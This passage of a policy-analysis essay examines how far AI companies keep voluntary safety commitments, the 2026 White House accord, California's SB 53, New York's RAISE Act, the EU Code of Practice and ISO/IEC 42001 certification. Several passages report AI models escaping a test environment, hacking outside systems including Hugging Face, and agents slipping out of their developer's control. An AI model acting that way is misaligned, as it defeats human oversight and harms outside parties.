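Ten months before the Seoul summit, the White House collected a broader set of promises from AI companies, ranging from rewarding people who find flaws to protecting children. Researchers later checked each signer's public record against the text. In September 2026, a different president obtained a much shorter pledge, mostly from companies that had signed the first one.

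### Eight promises and sixteen signers

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence features. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe them, all sixteen accepted essentially the same eight commitments:

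1. Red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, using both staff and outside experts.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them.
6. Publish what each model can and can't do, what it is suitable for, and the results of safety tests.
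7. Study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens understand it.

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. That would have exempted most of the second group's models, so the September text covered models more powerful than the signer's own best model. Neither version assigned anyone to check whether the companies kept their promises.

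### What the signers could show

Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. A company scored 1 only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it was doing what the excerpt described. Only Google and Inflection scored 1 on "empowering trust and safety teams", which required a company to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the full team settled the rest.

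The average score was 53%.

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

(The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each, but only the scores shown here reproduce its averages.)

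Apple signed less than six months before the cut-off date, so its score is hard to compare with the others. The next table uses the individual scores to compare the two larger groups on each commitment.

| Commitment | All sixteen | July 2023 group | September 2023 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI content | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 71% | 41% |
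| Information sharing | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 43% | 33% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 38% | 13% |

In the highest row, marking AI content, companies got full marks even if their models produced no audio or images, but the eight companies whose models did still averaged 84%. In the lowest row, protecting model weights, Palantir got full marks because it isn't a frontier developer, and those marks account for the September group's entire 13%. Without them, the average for all sixteen companies falls to 17%, the figure in the paper's abstract.

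Companies also met some indicators within a commitment much more often than others. All sixteen described what their models could do, which is useful advertising. Five of the July group published safety evaluations, but none of the September group did.

### Adopting for use or for appearances

Organisational researchers have a theory that would predict this drop between early and late signers. In *Customization or Conformity?* (1997), James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell studied the spread of total quality management among more than 2,700 American hospitals. In this method, staff continually measure and improve their own work. The researchers used survey answers and archival records to compare each hospital's quality practices with the standard version of the method. They also examined how conformity related to efficiency and to legitimacy, meaning outsiders' acceptance of the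 hospital as properly run.

Early adopters tended to adapt the method to their own problems and gained efficiency. Later adopters tended to copy the standard version, which brought legitimacy but smaller efficiency gains. Contact with other hospitals encouraged adaptation at first and conformity later.

This happens because the meaning of a practice changes as it spreads. The first hospital to start a quality programme needs a practical reason. Once most hospitals have a programme, a hospital without one looks negligent, so the rest start one whether or not it helps them.

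Moore's pragmatists wait for proof that a product works before using it, but the late adopters in the hospital study could benefit from adopting the practice even if it did little for them. If AI safety standards spread the way the hospital practice did, there would be no chasm, because companies in both the early and late majorities would adopt the standard for appearances. A company that stayed out would lose its good reputation, which satisfies the third condition for self-sustaining adoption, but late adopters would fail the fourth by adopting the standard without carrying out its substance.

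### Did the later signers do less?

We should first consider two simpler explanations. One is that several commitments hardly applied to some of the September group. Palantir and Scale AI generally don't build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, so the researchers scored Palantir's AIP platform and Scale AI's Donovan instead. Wang and colleagues doubt that one set of commitments could suit sixteen such different businesses.

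This explains little of the gap. Without Palantir and Scale AI, the September group still averages 45%. Companies could also get full marks automatically for commitments that didn't apply to them, which raised some scores. If content marking and model-weight security are left out for every company, the July group averages 68% and the September group 40%, so the gap grows from 24 points to 28.

A second possibility is that the later signers did the work but didn't publish it. Only the sixth commitment promised public reports, and the researchers scored missing evidence as zero. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but lost the point for internal testing because it didn't show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Adobe lost it for much the same reason. Six of the seven July signers earned the point and only one of the eight September signers did,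 but the real difference in internal testing was probably smaller.

Silence doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The gap shrinks to 15 points on public reporting, where the promise itself was to publish, but it doesn't disappear.

Rewards for reporting flaws are a better comparison, because both simple explanations are weak in that case. Any company with an AI product can pay people to find its flaws, and it has good reason to advertise the scheme, since outsiders won't respond to an offer they haven't heard of. The July group earned 10 of 14 possible points on this commitment, and the September group earned 1 of 16.

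So the later signers probably did less, but that doesn't show that they signed for legitimacy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Their study has no baseline from before the signatures, so a company could score well for things it would have done anyway. The two groups also signed only two months apart, which left very little time for a norm to form. The White House arranged both rounds, so the order may reflect whom officials approached first.

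The red-teaming scores are weak evidence that appearances mattered. Half the September group earned the point for outside red-teaming, nearly the same share as in the July group, even though seven of the eight companies scored zero for internal red-teaming. Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point by taking part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. The legitimacy theory predicts this preference for visible acts, but the pattern may also arise because public events leave better evidence than internal tests do.

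Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, predicts the scores better than the date of signing does. Its six members are the six highest scorers and average 74%, while the other ten companies average 41%. Inflection signed in July 2023 but wasn't a member, and it scored about the same as the weaker September signers. The link is partly circular, because belonging to the forum helped companies earn points for sharing information. The members are also among the largest and best-funded developers, which may explain their scores more than anything they learned from each other.

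### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The six executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

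In the one-page accord, the companies promise "robust internal controls", an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. The voluntary rules include cybersecurity and biosecurity measures, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures. For instance, OpenAI's models had hacked into outside systems.

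The idea came from one of the companies. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he spoke with House Speaker Mike Johnson, then circulated a draft while Huang gathered support among the other guests. Administration officials reportedly helped shape the text.

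At first the accord had no timetable. A White House task force took charge of it and adopted a charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
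|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Bring in an auditor from outside the company |
| End of 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Meet minimum standards, set internally, for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

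The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the controls should ensure that models don't enter computer systems "in unexpected ways".

### What the accord inherits from 2023

Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, all but SpaceX had signed the 2023 commitments. Both texts are voluntary. The 2023 signers promised to keep their commitments until regulation arrived, while the accord says only that "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time.

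Most of the 2023 commitments concerned particular activities, such as red-teaming or marking images, whereas the accord concerns how a company supervises itself. It therefore addresses the main defect Wang and colleagues found in the earlier commitments, the lack of any way to monitor them. The researchers recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each type of company and open to public verification.

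The accord partly improves on the first point. It is much clearer whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date than whether it has "empowered" a team. But each company apparently decides what its "minimum internal standards" contain, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The same terms apply to Nvidia, best known for its chips, and to OpenAI, although the two companies face different risks.

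Public verification may get harder, because none of the five dated promises requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, whereas the 2023 signers promised to report safety test results. Researchers repeating the 2025 study could count the auditors but might not learn what they found. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the problem is real if a developer can choose a lenient auditor.

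The administration had already faced criticism over secrecy. Three weeks before the signing, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release a separate voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier AI systems. Keeping the framework secret prevents other developers from copying it as a standard.

### The companies that stayed out

Microsoft and Amazon both signed the 2023 commitments and were among the six best performers in the study. In 2026, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it.

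The accord has no penalties, and as of early December neither company that stayed out appears to have suffered for it. Trump called the text "morally binding", but that could apply only to those who signed it. The signers are worse off in one respect, because they now have deadlines they could miss. The accord therefore doesn't yet meet the third condition for self-sustaining adoption, that staying out is worse for a company than joining.

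The two absences also fit poorly with the legitimacy theory. If signing had become a basic mark of respectability, large companies with extensive government business would be reluctant to leave the talks without signing. Two months may be too soon for such a norm to form, though, and companies that already publish safety frameworks may feel they have enough legitimacy.

The way the accord spread fits Moore's account. One executive wrote the text and another recruited their peers, so the companies didn't have to rely on an enthusiast's word. But this happened in preparation for a meeting with the president, after a summer of safety failures, so it isn't evidence that companies join without pressure. Companies that write their own obligations can also make them easy to meet.

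### Can a pledge outlast its sponsor?

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the companies' 2023 commitments were not undone. Their survival on paper is weak evidence of durability, because there was no monitoring or penalties to abolish and a new administration could ignore them.

The evidence behind the scores stops on 31 December 2024, about three weeks before Biden, who had asked for the promises, left office. The scores therefore can't show whether companies kept their promises afterwards. Applying the same 30 indicators to documents from 2026 would directly test the second condition, that few adopters retreat when the pressure lifts.

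Some of the practices were vulnerable to a change of government from the start. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a safety forum through a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government agency. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government through agreements with the same institute. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and changed its mission. A reward scheme for reporting flaws doesn't depend on a government agency, so it should be easier to sustain.

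By the same reasoning, the accord's deadlines are its most fragile part, since they depend on a task force that the next president could disband. The accord's internal teams and board committees may last longer, because they stay in place until a company decides to close them, and the auditors will have a commercial reason to argue against that.

Trump's term runs until January 2029, which gives the signers about two years to make these arrangements routine. But while the White House is setting dates and calling meetings, compliance will be weak evidence that the companies would keep their auditors without being asked.

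## Disclosure laws in California and Europe

No government could fine a company for breaking either White House pledge. Frontier safety frameworks also began as voluntary policies, but California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have them. Both let companies decide much of the content, so the legal requirements are close to the voluntary standard, but companies now have a legal reason to follow it.

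### How SB 53 works

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter. The 2024 bill would have created a state board to oversee developers of models costing more than $100 million to train (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for an alternative.

The experts proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so they design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the experts' recommendations (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

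SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on large developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold must publish a basic report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

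| What a large developer must do | When |
|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | At all times, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish any material change to the framework and justify it | Within 30 days |
| Publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments for a new model | By the day of release |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
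| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model does this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

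The law requires a developer to describe the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, but it lets the developer choose those thresholds and sets no level of safety of its own. Since 2026, a large developer can be penalised for ignoring its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

A $1 million fine is very little for a company of this size. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping a test it promised in its framework and launching a model sooner. Even if the fine is certain, the developer comes out $9 million ahead. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, which would have cancelled the gain. The example leaves out bad publicity and other lawsuits, which may worry a company more than the fine.

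### The first year of enforcement

California doesn't appear to have imposed any penalty under SB 53 so far. The first prominent accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's defence relied on proxy tests and its internal experts' judgment. OpenAI has said it lacks a definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work for long periods without human help. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought the company was treating clear criteria as ambiguous.

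The dispute shows a weakness in penalising companies for breaking rules they wrote themselves. SaferAI's researchers had found many framework commitments too vague for an outsider to check, and SB 53 makes those commitments enforceable without making them clearer.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The bill's definitions may explain the lack of coverage. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. During drafting, legislators had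 narrowed some of these categories to incidents that caused actual harm.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its models' behaviour, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

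According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has yet weighed these allegations. If they are accurate, the state's attorney general lacked much of the information he needed despite the state's disclosure law.

### New York and federal pre-emption

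New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

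New York is still building its enforcement staff. The office that will oversee developers made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

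Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, but it also prevents a hesitant company from learning how a rival handled a failure, which is the sort of evidence Moore's pragmatists want. California must publish anonymised summaries from January 2027, and these might provide some of that evidence.

Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. (AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, is a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation.)

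The main threat to all three is federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state law. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to do this through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

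Congress had passed no general rules for private AI systems by 4 November 2026, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). New York opened its registration portal six days later, so federal opposition has not stopped the states from preparing to enforce their laws.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and stricter duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

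The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers companies one way to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It commits them to write a safety framework, assess and reduce their models' risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, while signers benefit from "increased trust". When the Commission confirmed the Code in August 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signers could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the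 Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The European Commission lists 21 signers of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, although its safety framework scored above the median in SaferAI's assessment. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

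Nine of the twenty Seoul signers, counting xAI, have accepted the safety chapter. Seven had already published frameworks, and the other two are IBM and Mistral. If Mistral's models meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, the EU can now require the framework that Mistral promised at Seoul and had not published by mid-2026. However, the public may not see that framework, because the Code requires companies to give their frameworks to the AI Office but not always to publish them.

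Companies had a year to prepare before the EU could penalise them:

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Independent experts deliver the finished Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties for new models |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
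| August 2027 | Enforcement extends to models that were on the market before August 2025 |

*EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) gives the different dates for new and existing models. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has delayed the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028. But enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead on schedule (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

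The EU can now evaluate a model before its release, restrict access to it, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. Even a 2% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of

0.02 × €600 million = €12 million,

which is more than the developer in the earlier example saved by skipping a test.

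That chance depends on whether the EU can detect violations. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The AI Office's first requests still went into some detail. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, and he found the office very cooperative until enforcement began.

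### One company, two safety policies

Some companies now keep separate safety documents for legal compliance and voluntary commitments. Anthropic introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework as well as its Preparedness Framework. Just before enforcement began, it also explained how its practices match the EU Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

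A promise can be strong because it requires a lot or because breaking it has serious consequences. A regulator could enforce every specific sentence in a legal document, so a company's lawyers have good reason to keep the promises in it modest. The company can promise more in a voluntary policy because it can more easily take the promise back.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains conditional promises to delay a dangerous model. SB 53 doesn't require any developer to make such promises. Unless Anthropic repeats them in its compliance framework, it could probably drop them without breaking its duty to follow that framework. In general, voluntary policies are likely to contain more ambitious but less dependable promises than the legal documents.

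The separation may not be complete, though. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a voluntary policy might qualify. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. No court appears to have decided how either rule applies to a company with two policies.

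### Did voluntary frameworks make the laws possible?

The first companies to write frameworks and work under them showed legislators that requiring frameworks was feasible. SB 53's drafting record supports this, since legislators replaced the bill's term "safety and security protocols" with "frontier AI frameworks", which is close to the companies' own term. Developers can meet the reporting requirement with the model reports that many already publish. Brookings, a think tank, observes that much of SB 53 puts into law what major companies already claim to do.

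But SB 1047 would also have required safety protocols, and legislators were debating it in 2024, before most of the twelve frameworks existed. Voluntary adoption may have influenced the form of the eventual law more than it influenced whether California passed one.

Early adopters may also have wanted the law to bind their rivals, since a company that already pays for a safety practice is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals must pay for it too. Anthropic fits this explanation because it had the oldest framework and was the only frontier developer that the Assembly committee named among SB 53's supporters.

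OpenAI fits less well. It was the second company to adopt a framework, yet it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). By then, OpenAI had tightened its security at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

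OpenAI therefore started asking for a stricter law after it had begun paying for stricter practices, as the explanation predicts. But it had also just suffered an embarrassing security failure, which gave it another reason to look responsible. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules could form a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young ones often can't. The $500 million revenue threshold limits this effect on smaller competitors for now.

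The evidence from New York is weaker. 張 reports, without naming a source, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year and endorsed it a month after the governor signed it. A company gives up very little by endorsing a law that has already passed.

### Does the law only require what most companies already do?

The next table uses METR's comparison of the twelve published frameworks as a check. It lists METR's counts beside the topics that an SB 53 framework must cover, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

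| Element | Frameworks with it, of 12 | Does SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | Yes |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes, through internal governance |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | Yes |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Yes, for unreleased weights |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes |
| When or how often to test | 9 | Only indirectly, through reports at each release |
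| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No, only a review of risks before deployment |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | No |

SB 53 requires the most common elements of companies' frameworks and leaves out the rarest, including both kinds of halt, which are potentially the most expensive promises in a framework. In this respect, the law did settle on what most companies were already doing.

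It goes beyond METR's nine elements on some other points. A framework must explain how the company uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. Developers must also protect certain employees who report dangers. Some companies already did some of these things.

The drafting record suggests that lobbying lowered the legal minimum. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry. The changes included removing independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly committee attributes these changes to "opposition concerns". Two trade groups still opposed the bill, and three others opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

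New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The version that takes effect in January closely follows California's approach of requiring disclosure.

Companies can voluntarily do more than a low legal minimum requires, but the law doesn't stop them from backing away later. The six companies in the 2026 White House accord promised to bring in outside auditors by the end of that year, four years before SB 53's abandoned audit rule would have started. But Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Even when a company changes the framework that the law requires it to have, it only has to publish a justification.

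### Does law complete voluntary adoption or replace it?

A practice that companies follow only to avoid a fine doesn't meet the test for self-sustaining adoption. Schirtzinger points out that government programmes can change the usual order of adoption, and this applies even more strongly to a legal requirement.

Some voluntary behaviour is still visible under these laws, because developers below the legal thresholds can choose whether to publish and those above them can choose whether to promise more than the minimum. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's computing threshold, even though US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than similar American models. If DeepSeek's models were still below the threshold in December 2026, SB 53 did not require the policy DeepSeek published that month. But DeepSeek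 was facing a planned Chinese law, so its policy is not clear evidence of voluntary adoption.

A law could also push adoption that began voluntarily past a tipping point, so that companies would keep the practice even if the law were repealed. Whether this works depends on which practice the law covers.

Publishing a safety framework is a good candidate for a self-sustaining standard, because it costs a company little to continue once it has trained its staff and written its procedures. Holding back a profitable model may never become self-sustaining, however many companies do it. If so, it needs a law that binds competitors and stays in force. California's law requires companies to publish frameworks, which was the practice most likely to last without a law, but lets each company decide whether to hold back a profitable model.

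If Congress pre-empted the state laws without replacing them and companies kept publishing detailed frameworks, that would be the first good evidence that the practice no longer needs those laws. The test would be partial, because any developer that sells its models in Europe would still have to satisfy the AI Office. The clearest evidence would be companies continuing to publish details that state law had required and the EU doesn't, such as a public justification for each material change to a framework.

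## ISO/IEC 42001 and demand from customers

Moore built his model for markets with many cautious business customers. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest of the AI standards to having such a market, because any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can adopt it. A software company might want the certificate just to reassure the banks and hospitals it sells to. If the pressure to adopt the standard comes from customers, it could keep spreading whatever US and EU policymakers do.

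### What an auditor certifies

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which KPMG (2025) describes as the policies, processes and controls an organisation uses to govern its AI. In practice, the organisation decides who is responsible for AI, assesses the risks, manages the quality of its data and monitors each system throughout its life.

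According to DQS, a certifier, the standard has ten clauses and four annexes, one of which lists controls for AI. The clauses follow the same structure as ISO's other management standards, so much of the routine will be familiar to a company already certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. For that company, the AI standard may be close to one of Schirtzinger's refinements, which have no chasm to cross.

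An organisation gets its certificate from a certifier it hires, not from ISO, and an accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. CertBetter's *Industry News* describes a two-stage audit, yearly checks and a three-year cycle. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, obtained its certificate in November 2024 and reports that its first yearly check, in November 2025, produced no findings. The certificate covers four named AI services, so a customer of any other AWS service can't rely on it.

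ISO/IEC 42001 certification is stricter than a frontier safety framework in one respect, because an outsider regularly checks whether the organisation follows its own procedures. But the auditor assesses the organisation, not the model. *Cyber security e AI* (Savini, 2026), slides from the certifier DNV, distinguishes the AI system, which is a product or service, from what the certificate covers.

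ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the acceptable level of risk to the organisation, so two developers could respond differently to the same risk and both pass the audit. If each found that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, one might cancel the release, while the other might record the risk, add a filter, have a senior manager accept the remaining risk and release the model. Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025. Thirteen months later it dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in a management standard of this kind would have prevented that.

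### Certified AI developers

AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* lists Anthropic, IBM, the software company UiPath, and Singapore's Changi Airport among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a weaker source because it is an unsigned reference page, adds Microsoft. The next table compares the four large AI developers' certificates with METR's December 2025 descriptions of their safety frameworks.

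| Company | What the certificate covers | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Four AWS services | Yes, but no conditions for halting development |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system | Yes, with all nine of METR's elements |
| IBM | Its Granite models | None for severe risks |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot, among others | Yes, with all nine of METR's elements |

IBM, with a certificate but no framework for severe risks, shows how little the two standards overlap.

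### Fewer than 400 certificates

Early records are so poor that sources disagree about which company was certified first. The AI Governance Handbook says it was Anthropic, in January 2025. Savini says it was Cognizant, an IT services company, in December 2024, though AWS had announced its own certificate a month earlier.

Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, a notice from the global association of accreditation bodies, announced in October 2026 that ISO's yearly survey had covered ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time. The survey gives an official count of certificates valid on 31 December 2025. One year of data can't show whether growth has stalled, so any trend has to come from unofficial figures.

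AI Era reports that more than 100 organisations were certified within 18 months of the standard's publication, or by mid-2025. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry compilations that put the number at about 350 by mid-2026. In October 2026, a press release from Aventra Group, a technology company in Kuala Lumpur, put it at "fewer than 400" (LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026)). National figures are patchier. Aventra counts fewer than ten holders in Malaysia, and Savini reports that DNV had issued 46 certificates worldwide by 23 June 2026, six of them in Italy.

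Whether 400 is a lot depends on how many organisations might adopt the standard. One reasonable group to count is organisations that already pay for an information-security audit. Global STD (2025) gives 96,709 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for 2024. Some of those organisations won't use AI. *ISO/IEC 42001*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, gives a figure of 20% for EU enterprises using AI in 2025. The share is probably higher among security-conscious companies, so applying 20% gives a low estimate of the number of potential adopters.

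| Possible adopters | Number | Share with ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of ISO/IEC 27001 | 96,709 | At most 0.4% |
| The same, if only 20% use AI | About 19,300 | At most 2.1% |
| Signers of the Seoul commitments | 20 | At least 15% |

(The shares in the top two rows assume 400 certificates and treat each ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as one organisation. The bottom row counts Amazon, Anthropic and IBM. Microsoft would raise it to 20%.)

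In the wider market of ISO/IEC 27001 holders, ISO/IEC 42001 is still within the first 2.5% of adopters, whom Rogers calls innovators. It would need about 39 times as many certificates to reach 16%, where Moore places the chasm. Among the Seoul signers, adoption is already at about 16%. The standard can therefore appear to have barely started or to be about to stall, depending on which group is treated as its market.

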